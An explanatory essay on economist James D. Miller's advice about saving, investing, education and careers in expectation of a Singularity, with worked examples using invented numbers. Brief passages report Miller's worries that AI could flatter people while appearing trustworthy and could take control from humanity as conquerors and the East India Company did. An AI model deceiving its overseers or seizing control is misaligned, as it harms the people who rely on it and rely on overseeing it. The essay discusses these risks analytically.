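# James D. Miller's advice on saving, work and survival before the Singularity

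## Who is James Miller, and what future was he advising people to prepare for?

James D. Miller is an economist who has taught at Smith College in Massachusetts since 1996. In October 2012 he published *Singularity Rising*, a book for general readers about the Singularity, a period in which intelligence far above today's human level transforms civilisation. The most prominent earlier writer on the idea was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave 2045 as the most likely date. Miller approached the subject as an economist, and in the book he both explains the technology and advises readers on how to live before the Singularity.

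Miller's curriculum vitae lists a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago. It also lists a microeconomics textbook, a book on game theory, an unsuccessful run for the Massachusetts State Senate as the Republican nominee in 2004, and nearly a decade of columns for the magazine BetterInvesting, including "Bogle Explains the Math Behind Indexing" and "Time Bomb: Unfunded Pensions". He was writing these columns on ordinary investing when he spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI and its consequences. That year he also joined Alcor, a cryonics organisation that preserves bodies or brains at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Smith College's *James Miller* page still lists the economics of future technology among his fields, along with game theory and law and economics.

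Reviewers treated the book more as an introduction than as research. Rothman, in *Editor’s Blog Review*, written for H+ Magazine, recommended it to newcomers but warned that anyone who already followed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his circle would find no surprises. The economist Robin Hanson, whose ideas take up much of one chapter, wrote in *Miller’s Singularity Rising* that Miller was usually content to be a tutor, explaining common positions and adding a few arguments of his own.

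### Three routes, four outcomes

In a 2012 article for Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, published a few months before the book, Miller defined the Singularity as a threshold at which AIs "at least as smart as humans", augmented human minds, or both radically remake civilisation. By this definition, AIs need only match human intelligence, provided that the world changes as a result, and augmented human minds could bring about the Singularity without them. In a podcast that The Technology Liberation Front summarised in November 2012, Miller explained that either kind of mind would be enough because economic output comes from human brains, so much better brains, or computers that surpass them, could yield output nobody can now imagine.

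One route is an AI that improves itself. Miller repeated the book's description of it in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Miller was a research adviser. In this description, a human-level AI examines its own source code, finds a possible improvement and builds a copy that contains it. If tests show that the copy is smarter, it takes over and begins the same search, now able to find changes that its predecessor missed. Miller saw a significant chance that this loop would take an AI from human level to orders of magnitude smarter within days. Such an event is usually called an intelligence explosion or, more casually, "foom", and it would produce a superintelligence, an intelligence much more capable than the best humans at nearly every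 mental task.

Hanson doubted that an AI could advance so quickly, and Miller set out his objection at length (pages 215–216). Hanson argued that a James Bond villain on a private island, with a handful of henchmen, would not out-invent the world's weapons industry, and that one clever machine would face the same odds against all of humanity. Miller granted that an AI only a little smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would lose that race, but he thought a sufficiently smart one could win. Their real dispute is over whether an AI could get from the first level to the second before anyone else caught up. In the interview, Miller conceded that the record of past technologies supports Hanson's view.

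Brain emulation, the subject of chapter 13, is the route Hanson has done most to develop. An emulation is a computer copy of a particular human brain that can think and work as the original did. Because copying software is cheap, Miller imagined a large economy with many such workers. He focused mostly on the consequences for ordinary humans, though he noted that many emulations could themselves die of poverty or obsolescence. According to Hanson, Miller made no overall judgement of this world beyond using the word "dystopian" once.

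The remaining route is biological. Miller thought it extraordinarily unlikely that evolution had already reached the limit of human ability with Einstein and von Neumann. In the *Cryonics* article, he argued that falling gene scanning costs would soon expose the genetic basis of genius. Somebody (he expected China) would then create people smarter than any who have lived, and their discoveries would speed up everything else.

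Miller called the Singularity a "variance booster", and its possible outcomes do differ widely. Four cases cover most of what matters for personal decisions about money and work. Miller did not propose this division, but his work on the Singularity touches on each case.

1. Extinction: humanity dies out, and no earlier plan of any kind pays off.
2. Abundance for everyone: the Singularity goes well, and people grow so rich that, as Miller told cryonicists worried about waking up without skills, having nothing to sell would not impoverish them.
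3. Collapsing wages with rich owners of capital: machines or emulations do nearly all work for less than a human needs to live on, and income flows to people who hold capital, which is wealth that earns income without its owner's labour, such as shares, land and machines. The publisher's outline of the book, reprinted by Danaylov (2013), in *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising*, has billions of cheap AIs doing this to wages, but that wording is the publisher's.
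4. No Singularity in the reader's lifetime: progress stalls or takes too long, and ordinary prudence turns out to have been right.

Miller used a coarser scheme when he analysed companies that try to build human-level AI. Such a company fails, makes its investors rich, or causes a "foom" that destroys the value of money. The last category includes both extinction and utopia. Grouping them is reasonable for an investor, whose shares would be worthless either way, but a person deciding how careful to be on the road has to distinguish between them.

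### Expectation as a cause

Miller's starting thesis was that merely expecting a Singularity could change how people behave, whether or not one ever comes. He presented it at the 2008 Summit, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008), which drew on an article in Wired. He argued that believers would save less for retirement, pushing up interest rates, and would spend more on safety so that they would live to see the Singularity.

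Many decisions, such as taking out a mortgage or contributing to a pension, have costs now and benefits decades away, so they depend on what a person expects the world to look like by then. When that expectation changes, the decision changes today, whether or not the expectation is correct. But one believer changes only one household's plans, and interest rates would move only if believers controlled a large part of the economy's savings.

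His most developed example concerns investors. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity* (2012), Miller set out how such a firm's incentives could work against everyone else's interests, and in the interview with Muehlhauser he illustrated this with an asteroid. If a huge asteroid may strike the Earth, a person should bet everything that it will miss, because if he loses, nobody will be left to pay. Suppose a company must similarly choose between two research plans, each with an illustrative 10% chance of success. If the safe plan fails, nobody is harmed, and the investor will wish he had bought other shares. The dangerous plan kills everyone if it fails, so other shares would have been no better for him. The dangerous plan is therefore easier to finance, and Miller thought it would attract money even though he called it "evil".

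Muehlhauser objected that investors, unlike people watching an asteroid, can refuse to pay. Miller answered that one investor's refusal changes almost nothing, because another investor will step in and another firm will try. Hanson, replying in the same volume as Miller's chapter, accepted Miller's reasoning but not his premises. He expected an industry of many competing firms, each adding a small part, whereas Miller had imagined a single public company remaking the world overnight. If Hanson is right, this distortion mostly disappears, but the broader claim about expectations still holds, because people can also expect a gradual transformation.

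Fifteen years after the Summit, Miller returned to that broader claim in *Expecting the Future*, a chapter in *Forecasting with Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2023). He suggested that people may save less whether they expect extreme wealth or catastrophe, and that the young may invest less in education if they expect AI to make their skills obsolete before middle age. He also extended the claim to governments, suggesting that politicians might borrow against an expected boom and that the United States and China might come into conflict over the military value they expect AI to have.

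More recently, Miller has offered a medical decision of his own as an example. He had a stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, and doctors gave him conflicting advice about radiation treatment. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he explained that he leaned towards waiting because AI might kill everyone, which would make a risky treatment pointless, or might soon bring a much safer one. He barely considers the possibility that AI will do neither for decades, which is when waiting could do him the most harm.

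All of this describes what people will do, or what a self-interested investor would do, which may differ from what a reader should do. If many believers stop saving and interest rates rise, anyone who keeps saving earns more on every dollar, so the case for joining the believers weakens as the prediction comes true. Miller also gave direct advice. He ends the book's introduction by promising one "concrete, actionable recommendation" that he thought too shocking to reveal at once. When he quoted the passage to the readers of *Cryonics*, he invited them to guess what it was.

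### Hanson's objection

Hanson objected that Miller discusses several paths to superintelligence without saying which he thinks likely or when any might happen, yet advises readers as if something will happen in their lifetimes. Hanson also noted that the book treats emulations only as a crowded economy and other AI only as a single all-powerful machine, without explaining why there could not be an economy of many AIs.

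The charge is slightly harsh on timing. Hanson himself noted that Miller called Kurzweil's 2045 forecast "robust", and a reader aged 40 in 2012 would be 73 in 2045. But endorsing Kurzweil's date is not the same as giving a probability.

A defender of Miller could reply that no precise forecast is necessary, because a modest probability is often enough to change a decision. Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit of well-being for certain and brings 20 if a Singularity arrives in the person's lifetime. It is worth taking whenever

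probability × 20 > 1,

that is, at any probability above 5%. Even a sceptic might accept that. Raise the cost to 10, which might stand for giving up a career, and the required probability becomes 50%. So the reply works for cheap steps with large payoffs and fails for drastic ones.

Whether a preparation makes sense also depends on how much longer a person expects to live. Suppose two people both put the chance of a Singularity at 1% in each year. One expects to live another forty years, which gives about a 33% chance of a Singularity in that time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The other expects to live ten more years, which gives just under 10%. A preparation that requires at least a 20% chance would be worthwhile for the first person but not the second.

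The biggest problem for the reply is that a step's value can depend on the route the Singularity takes. For example, a step might cost 1 and return 8 only if wages collapse while owners of capital grow rich. If two readers each believe in a 30% chance of a Singularity, the one who assigns half of that to collapsing wages expects a return of 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 and should act, while the one who assigns a third of it expects 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 and should not. They can't decide by knowing only that something big will probably happen. Hanson's complaint therefore has little force against inexpensive measures that help in several of the four cases, but considerable force against any advice that helps in only one.

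### From variance to doom

Miller has since become gloomier and more specific about the odds. In the 2012 *Cryonics* article, he described both the destruction of "everything we care about" and an unimaginable utopia as possible outcomes, but did not estimate the probability of either. By May 2023, he had cautiously estimated humanity's chances of survival at between ten and forty percent in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (Miller, 2023).

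His view changed partly because of how he saw companies behave. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on "oracle" AI, systems confined to sending and receiving messages. He then found it plausible that people would deploy powerful AI with extreme caution. Three years later he expected firms to deploy it as soon as it became commercially viable. Each developer can reason that if the technology is deadly, a rival will release it anyway, so holding back gains nothing. He had made the same argument about investors in 2012. He also doubted that anyone could tell a trustworthy AI from a flatterer, and compared humanity's position to King Lear's with his daughters.

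Miller's limited hope came from economics. Superintelligences of unequal power might each fear becoming the weaker party one day, so they might respect property rights, including those of humans, to avoid setting a precedent for seizure. He said this could fail if one AI eliminated its rivals or if the AIs ran their markets without people. If it worked, humans could live far better than they do now, even though the machines would control most of the available resources.

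The range of ten to forty percent is a loose estimate. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us* bases part of it on possible intervention by extraterrestrials. It assigns a 10% chance that they are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop a murderous AI, and a 50% chance that they would do so without wiping out humanity. Multiplying these gives a floor of 2.5%.

In January 2026 Miller published *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI as part of an effort to rebuild his intellectual life after the stroke. It pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with cases where something similar has already done serious harm. For example, Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires with small forces. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India, which suggests a slower loss of control than the explosion of days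 or hours in the 2012 book. The cases show that weaker parties have lost everything to stronger ones, often without seeing it coming. Because Miller chose them for having ended badly, they can't be used to estimate how frequently this happens.

Miller's timeline has also shortened. In 2012 he relied on Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045. In the essay about his stroke, he doubted that people would still be employable in five or ten years. If he is right, the assumption that the Singularity will come "in their lifetimes" is no longer the weak point in his advice for readers of almost any age. The harder part of Hanson's question is then which outcome to prepare for.

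## Should someone who expects a Singularity save less, and what should they own?

Miller's best-documented view on saving is his 2008 forecast that believers in a Singularity would save less for retirement. According to The Kurzweil Library's summary of his talk, he also expected mortgage patterns to change. The summary doesn't specify how much less a believer should save or which assets to buy.

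Taken alone, Miller's reasoning still implies that someone who expects a Singularity should spend. People save for old age because they expect to need the money more then than now, and they wouldn't need it after either extinction or abundance. But judging by their titles, his articles for ordinary investors favour patience. He published "The Get-Rich-Slow Scheme" in 2003 and "6 Steps to the 'get rich slow' scheme" in December 2015, three years after the book. Whether a reader should spend or save depends on how likely each of the four outcomes is and how useful savings would be in each.

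### What a saved dollar is worth

Economists compare such cases by the marginal value of money, which is how much better off one more dollar makes a person in each one. The table gives a possible value for a saved dollar in each outcome, where a dollar spent today is worth 1. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Miller's.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of a saved dollar | Probability × value |
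|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance for everyone | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Collapsing wages, rich owners of capital | 20% | 3 | 0.60 |
| No Singularity | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.93 |

A saved dollar is worth 3 when wages collapse because its owner has lost a salary and needs it badly, and because the shares it bought have gone up. Overall, saving comes out slightly worse than spending, but nearly two thirds of the total comes from the wage-collapse row. Moving ten percentage points of probability from that row to abundance lowers the total to 0.64.

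Moving ten points from abundance to extinction, on the other hand, lowers the total by only 0.01. People who expect a Singularity can therefore decide how much to save without knowing whether superintelligence will be wonderful or fatal, but they do need an opinion about wages.

There is still reason to save when the total is below 1, because a retired person's first dollars pay for food and rent and so matter far more than later ones. Suppose someone has $100 to divide between now and old age, with no other income and no interest, and that doubling their spending halves the value of the next dollar. The best plan is then to multiply the amount they spend now by the total from the table, and keep that much for old age. They keep $50 if the total is 1, $48 if it is 0.93, and $39 if it is 0.64.

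The 0.1 for abundance is open to dispute. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had argued that technology able to manufacture huge quantities of everything would make money obsolete. Hibbard (2012) replied in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* that some things would stay scarce: land on Earth, influence over public policy, and "intelligent matter", which people would want in unlimited amounts if they could add it to their own minds. A reader who would be content with good health and a comfortable home can keep the 0.1. One who would want a particular stretch of coast, or a bigger mind than other people have, might raise it to 0.5, which would bring the total to 1.05.

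### How much less to save

In 2025, David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies global catastrophes, proposed that people multiply the amount they would otherwise save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year and sees a 30% chance of no transformative AI by retirement would save $3,000.

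This amounts to keeping only the last row of the table and dropping the 0.60 from collapsing wages. Denkenberger knew that savings might still matter after AI arrives, but his formula has no term for this. He noted that governments might pay no basic income, or too little, and that savings are worth more to people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon.

Denkenberger's rule also sets saving a little too low on its own terms. If only the last row counts, the person with $100 should keep $23 for later, which is 46% of the normal $50, but the rule would allow only 30%. The less people save, the more each saved dollar would help them if they needed it. Denkenberger's first calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than his rule does.

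Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has gone further. *Ex–Google engineer hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported in October that he still has the 401(k) he opened while working at Google, a tax-favoured American retirement account, but has not paid into it for a decade. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. He also said he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", so mass job loss, the outcome that most favours saving, plays little part in his thinking.

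If the probability of extinction in the table rises to 50% and the other three shrink in proportion, the total falls to 0.58, and the person with $100 would keep $37. Miller later gave worse odds in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us*, where he put humanity's chance of survival at ten to forty percent. If the danger came before retirement, the same method would give totals between 0.12 and 0.47, and the person would keep between $10 and $32. Odds like these justify saving far less than usual, but only someone who is nearly certain of extinction, or who already has enough saved, as Soares may have in his old account, has reason to save nothing.

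The usual reply is that people should still plan for being wrong. Soares does not regard extinction as inevitable and says he does everything he can to prevent it. If he succeeds, he will grow old and need money. In the online discussion *Rational retirement plans*, one participant argued for planning only the next 20 years, since dollars would return almost nothing after that. Another cited the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that people should save because a pile of money will be useful in some futures, but asked which futures and how likely they were. The table is one way to answer that. The economist Allison Schrager gave a similar reply to Elon Musk's prediction that abundance will make retirement saving unnecessary within a decade or two. She is optimistic about AI and has invested in an index fund because of that optimism, but in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement* she told readers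 to keep saving.

Saving unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than failing to save. Someone who saves $10,000 a year for ten years and then dies with everyone else has given up some holidays and a better car. Someone who skips those ten years of saving and survives has about $126,000 less, if investments earn 5% a year after inflation, and about $334,000 less after another twenty years. They can't recover that growth by starting to save again when the evidence changes.

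Employer matching changes the calculation further, and Denkenberger also made an exception for it. If an employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, the total rises from 0.58 to 1.16, and a worker should take the match even if the odds of extinction are 50%.

### Do believers raise interest rates?

Miller's prediction about interest rates matters to a saver because it determines how much the market pays for waiting. The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation is subtracted. A standard rule in economics explains it roughly as follows:

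real rate = impatience + (scaling × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be richer next year would rather spend now, while they are poorer, so borrowers must offer them more to save. The scaling measures how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Extinction risk raises the rate because a lender may not live to collect. With 1% impatience, a scaling of 1 and 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8%. Without extinction risk but with 30% growth, a figure some forecasters use for an economy transformed by AI, the rate is 31%.

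In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rule in a post titled *AGI and the EMH* to ask whether investors expected transformative AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information.) If many investors expected either explosive growth or extinction, long-term real interest rates would be high, but they were low. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year.

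The paper then presents a model in which the chance of transformative AI arriving each year starts at 2% and rises to 4% by the late 2030s. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. The model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8% with no chance of AI and 5.9% with these chances of AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. Raising the probability of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, which fits Miller's claim that hope and dread have much the same effect on saving.

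Some evidence suggests that people behave as Miller expected. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and a few papers finding that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. They consider the nuclear studies weak. The Malawi result is more convincing because the treatment reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare them. But it concerns only a person's own death, and someone who expects their children to outlive them may still save for them.

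It is harder to extend the argument from households to bond markets. Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates went with higher later growth, but inflation-linked bonds are recent, so there is little data. A commenter pointed out that thirty years of British data contain only about two separate fifteen-year periods. The same commenter looked at eight centuries of Bank of England figures and saw a strongly negative relationship.

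Others doubted that bond prices could reveal beliefs about AI. A hedge-fund trader wrote that nobody in the interest-rate markets was discussing growth driven by AI, and that these markets rarely price events more than a year or two ahead. Yudkowsky argued that a trader who takes extinction seriously has little reason to bet on it, since he dies if he is right and loses his job if he is wrong. Miller's asteroid argument, that a bet on doom can never pay, supports the same conclusion. The authors answered that a bet on rising rates pays as soon as other investors become worried, which could be well before any disaster. That holds if AI speeds up growth or causes visible trouble first, but not if superintelligence arrives overnight.

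Another objection, which Decker (2025) made in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, is that growth also brings new and better goods. If a future dollar can buy something wonderful that nobody can have today, people may save more to buy it, and rates will fall. A reader replying to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted this but thought that new goods had historically only lessened the fall in the value of extra money, not reversed it. New and better goods also make real rates harder to measure. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) predicted that AI would lower some prices but not others and benefit only some people, so inflation would vary more from person to person.

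Miller joined the debate with an online comment that gives a reason to doubt his 2008 prediction of rising interest rates. If everyone expects AI to be very good at making some product in five years, he wrote, firms that had planned to borrow money for a factory will cancel, because the factory would soon be obsolete. With less borrowing, interest rates fall. His 2008 prediction was based on how much people want to save, while the comment considered how much firms want to borrow. Both forces could operate at once, and Miller did not say which would be stronger. He had not abandoned the idea of rising rates, which his 2016 article "Genetically enhancing our children could raise interest rates" applied to the biological route.

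Fear of collapsing wages would also lower interest rates. People who expect to lose their jobs have good reason to save more, and if enough of them do, lenders will compete for borrowers. The baseline model has no such workers, because everyone in it either dies or shares in the growth.

The low rates of 2022 suggest that few investors expected a Singularity then, or that those who did had little influence on prices. They do not refute Miller, who predicted that rates would rise as more people came to expect one. A later rise would not prove him right without further evidence. The American 30-year rate rose two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI.

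The rule is more useful to individuals, who can put in their own numbers. Someone who expects ordinary growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction needs an 8% return to justify saving more, so at 1.6% they should save less. But the growth term refers to growth in a person's own spending. A worker who fears that automation will shrink their spending by 5% a year needs a return of only 1 − 5 + 5 = 1%, so at 1.6% they should save more, despite the same risk of extinction.

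### What to own

The table's value of 3 depends on the saver owning capital. Suppose losing a salary doubles the value of a dollar, and shares gain 50% after inflation when machines take over the work. A dollar in shares is then worth 3, but a dollar in a bond that only keeps up with inflation is worth 2, which lowers the table's total from 0.93 to 0.73. Someone who saves in case wages collapse should therefore hold assets that would rise in value if that happened.

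The blogger L Rudolf L made the general case in a December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. At present, money can't easily buy talent, and talented people without money can become rich. Once AI can do the work of talented people, anyone with money can buy as much of that work as they can afford, and people with only their labour to sell lose their chance to become rich.

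Critics reply that shares protect their owners only if the government enforces their claims. When labour earns nothing, politics and law determine everyone's income, and whoever holds power could tax the owners heavily or seize what they have. Miller hoped that superintelligences would respect property for fear of setting a precedent, but he doubted this enough to list ways it could fail. If owners have only an even chance of keeping their claims when wages collapse, the 3 in the table becomes 1.5 and the total falls to 0.63, which makes capital much less valuable as insurance.

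Even if property is safe, AI need not raise share prices at once. A simple formula sets the price of the whole stock market at

price = yearly dividends ÷ (real interest rate − growth of dividends).

Halperin pointed out that faster growth raises both terms in the brackets. With 1% impatience and a scaling of 1, the two increases cancel out, and shares cost 100 times their dividends however fast the economy grows. With a scaling of 2, shares cost 33 times their dividends at 2% growth but only 9 times at 10% growth. According to Halperin, economists disagree about whether the true scaling is above or below 1. A saver who can live on the growing dividends need not worry much about share prices, but one who has to sell shares in the first year of the boom might.

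Several commenters on Chow and colleagues' post preferred to buy the likely winners, naming Microsoft and the chip companies TSMC and ASML. Halperin replied that an unlisted company might build the decisive AI. With an index fund such as Schrager's, an investor doesn't have to guess which listed company will win, but still misses the unlisted ones. Land would be a reasonable addition if Hibbard is right that it stays scarce.

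Long-term fixed-rate bonds are the clearest thing to avoid. If many people come to believe in a Singularity and interest rates rise as Miller originally predicted, existing bonds will lose value because new ones will pay more. Chow and colleagues roughly estimate that a fund of long-dated inflation-linked American bonds would lose about 60% if real rates rose by three points. One commenter calculated that betting on a fall in bond prices would earn only about 2% a year if rates rose two points over twenty years, and the bet would lose money in a recession, when most other investments would be falling too.

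Someone who expects extinction or abundance has a reason to borrow. Chow and colleagues give the example of a $10 interest-free loan, which costs the borrower only $5 on average if there is a 50% chance that humanity will not survive the year. Few lenders offer large unsecured loans for decades, so the practical option for most households is a mortgage, which is perhaps what Miller had in mind in 2008. The danger is again that wages collapse, because the debt would remain after the salary meant to repay it had gone. A commenter passed on a friend's warning that in something like Hanson's economy of brain emulations, "you really don't want to owe money to anyone".

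## What should they study, and what work should they choose?

Education is also an investment. Students spend time and money to acquire human capital, the economists' term for skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings. The return arrives over decades, and graduates can't sell their skills to someone else when those skills start to lose value. Schooling is therefore worth less if machines may soon do the same work.

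Miller has used this reasoning mostly to predict what students will do. An AI-generated abstract of his book calls traditional models of education, savings and long-term investment "increasingly obsolete" but contains no advice to skip college. Whether young people should study less, as Miller predicted they might, depends on how soon they expect AI to overtake them and how quickly their training pays for itself.

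### When a degree stops paying

Suppose a degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages and adds $20,000 a year to earnings for 40 years, or $800,000 in all. (These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented and are not Miller's.) Now suppose that each year brings a 5% chance that the advantage ends for good. The expected gain is then

$20,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ $331,000.

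At a risk of 10% a year, it falls to about $177,000, less than the cost of the degree. The student breaks even at a risk of just under 9% a year.

How fast the training pays for itself matters more than how much it eventually brings in. The degree takes ten years to earn back its cost, while a one-year course that costs $30,000 and adds $6,000 a year takes five. The course has a much smaller total gain, $240,000, but is worth taking at a yearly risk of up to about 17%. As a rough rule, training pays if the yearly risk is below 1 ÷ (years to earn back the cost + 1).

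The calculation ignores discounting, which lowers the value of future money because money in hand can earn a return. If the student could earn 5% a year after inflation on shares, the degree's gain is worth about $343,000 today with no risk from AI and $187,000 with a 5% risk, so at that risk the degree now loses money. Enjoyment makes college more worthwhile, because a student who would pay $60,000 for the pleasure of four years there is in effect paying $140,000 for the higher earnings.

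Schooling is also poor insurance against a collapse in wages, the outcome in which people most need insurance. Graduates would badly miss the extra salary their education had brought, and the money spent on fees would not be in shares, which might have replaced some of it. After extinction or abundance, losing the extra salary would hardly matter.

On the other hand, AI might make education more valuable before making it worthless. In a November 2015 interview, published as Emerj's *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation?*, Miller said that over fifty years the rewards for high skill had risen while those for strength and hard work had fallen. He thought AI might learn some kinds of skilled writing, but that unskilled jobs were easier to automate. A student who shared these views had good reason to stay in school. If the degree's advantage grows by 3% a year until it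 ends, the expected gain at a 5% risk is about $513,000 instead of $331,000.

### The collapse that Miller feared

A degree also signals to employers that its holder is clever and works hard. That signal can stay valuable after the skills themselves are obsolete, provided employers still look for it. Miller had already argued that they might stop, in an August 2011 essay called "Get Out While You Can" in Inside Higher Ed, a news site for people who work in universities.

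Miller imagined that students attend college only to signal their ability to employers. If a few capable people stay away, employers think slightly less badly of everyone without a degree. More capable people then stay away, the stigma falls again, and enrolment could plunge. The investor Peter Thiel was trying to start something like this by paying 20 talented people under 20 to leave education. Miller granted that so few people would make no difference alone, but he took the message seriously.

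In the degree example, college covers its cost until the $20,000 advantage shrinks to $5,000, or to about $12,000 if there is a 5% yearly risk of obsolescence. Fear of AI could therefore help start the collapse in enrolment that Miller described, even while employers still valued degrees.

He also thought that governors short of money might replace tenured professors with online courses, and that parents might refuse to let their children borrow. If most rival colleges switched to online courses and halved their fees, trustees would struggle to justify keeping expensive staff. He told 40-year-old academics to consider the AI they would be competing with in 20 years, when he expected computers to be about a million times more powerful. That assumes computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the increase is only about a thousandfold.

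Despite the title, Miller advised professors to make contingency plans rather than resign. He also told them to build contacts outside academia, especially among former students who would make good bosses. He warned them not to count on editing or school teaching, because a collapse would flood those fields with other former professors. He called himself "far from certain" that a collapse would happen.

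A historian at Bethel replied within days in The Pietist Schoolman's *This is the End* (2011). He pointed out that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 enrolled in college had risen from 36% in 1999 to 41% in 2009. He also mocked the hedging, saying that the only thing easier than predicting the end of the world is predicting it without being sure. But the advice doesn't require certainty. Keeping in touch with former students takes a few hours a year, so a small chance of collapse is enough to justify it, though giving up tenure would have required a much higher one.

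The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2012) gave a reason to doubt that the signal would unravel. He agreed that higher education is largely signalling, but he thought students also signal conformity, and conformists attend ordinary colleges. The first people to leave would therefore look unconventional, however clever they were, and the stigma would survive. Caplan offered an even-odds bet that at least 190 of America's 200 leading national universities would still be in business at the start of 2023. In Econlib's *I Win My Education Bet with David Henderson* (2022), he reported winning a separate $100 bet, made in 2011, on the future of higher education.

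The sudden collapse did not come, though colleges did enter a difficult period around the time Miller was writing. Wally Boston's *Higher Education Landscape in 2013 (and 2024)* puts total American enrolment at a record of about 21 million in 2010 and 2011, and undergraduate enrolment at 15.4 million in 2021. The first figure includes graduate students, so the actual fall was smaller than the difference between the two. Online courses spread quickly, and more than 150 universities had joined the two big platforms, edX and Coursera, by mid-2014, but the courses mostly ran alongside the old colleges instead of replacing them.

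Miller returned to the subject in April 2017 with "Online Education: What I Got Wrong", also for Inside Higher Ed. In the title he concedes a mistake about online teaching, but it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about the signal or the politics. His warning about AI had a longer deadline, 20 years ending in 2031, and in 2026 it looks better than his warning about online courses. Miller himself still teaches a course on the economics of future technology at Smith College. He says students who hear his reasons for pessimism ask why he doesn't devote himself to having fun.

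### Work when machines are cheap

In the 2015 interview, Miller expected automation to create jobs as well as destroy them. If robots cut the price of a restaurant meal from $20 to $12, a household that buys 100 meals a year has $800 left for other things, and somebody has to supply them. He also did not think a lack of jobs would be a disaster. He told Emerj that the main error in such discussions is to assume that people are worse off without work, and he hoped that people would one day be able to choose whether to work.

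His book had already introduced the idea of "honorable unemployment", which Danaylov cited as an example of the book's utopian side. The phrase suggests a society where people can live without a job and without shame. That would require another source of income as well as a change in attitudes.

By 2026 Miller expected AI to destroy most jobs. He argued this in an essay, *No Humans Need Apply*, which the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected because he had used AI to help write it. He accepts that cheaper goods created new work in the past. Displaced farm workers could move into factories, and later into offices, because each machine replaced only particular tasks and people's broader mental abilities were still in demand. But AI can learn the new tasks too. In the restaurant example, the household still has its $800, but if machines supply whatever it buys next, little of the money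 will go to wages.

Miller expects software to change first, because cheaper programming makes it worthwhile to automate thousands of small office tasks that never justified an engineering project. Robots follow, and employers eventually redesign whole workplaces around them. He compares workers to horses, which breeders kept improving until engines replaced them.

Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Miller's example, robots take a second to make a doughnut and a minute to make a gravity controller. Humans take a minute to make a doughnut and can't make the controller. If humans trade 100 doughnuts for one controller, the robots spend a minute making it but save 100 seconds of baking, and the humans get a controller.

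But the humans need somewhere to bake, and if they depend on someone else's factory, its owner can choose between a robot that makes 3,600 doughnuts an hour and a human who makes 60. If the robot costs $10 an hour to run, the human's work is worth at most 17 cents an hour. Trade continues, but nobody can live on that wage. The argument assumes that robots are plentiful. As long as they are scarce and can be used to make more valuable things, owners will still hire people at higher wages.

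Miller's two positions share the same economics but differ about what machines can do. In 2015 he was thinking mainly of robots doing manual work, which left people free to do something else. His attitude to idleness has changed less. He still thinks people without jobs could live better than aristocrats once did, but he now stresses that whoever controls the machines could also imprison or kill them. He has reversed his implied advice to clever students. In 2015 high skill seemed the safest thing to have, but in the essay he offers little hope even for original work, because AI already helps to solve open problems in mathematics.

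The essay suggests that work people assign, finish and check on a screen will disappear first, and that physical work in messy surroundings will last longer. Licensing laws may keep some people employed after that, though more easily in services sold domestically than in export industries, because foreign customers won't pay extra to protect another country's workers. Someone who accepts this reasoning should look for work that is both legally protected and quick to train for. Medicine is protected but takes years of training, so an electrician's licence may be the better choice.

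### What has happened to beginners

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment describes a split between people who expect AI's gains to create many new jobs and people who fear that it will replace whole jobs. Miller has moved from the first group towards the second, but many economists have not. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubted that AI would leave a class of Americans permanently idle. Google's James Manyika had said in the same series that automating a task is much easier than automating a job. MIT Technology Review, which Ingram quoted, reviewed the research in May 2026 and found that AI had not yet begun to wipe out white-collar work.

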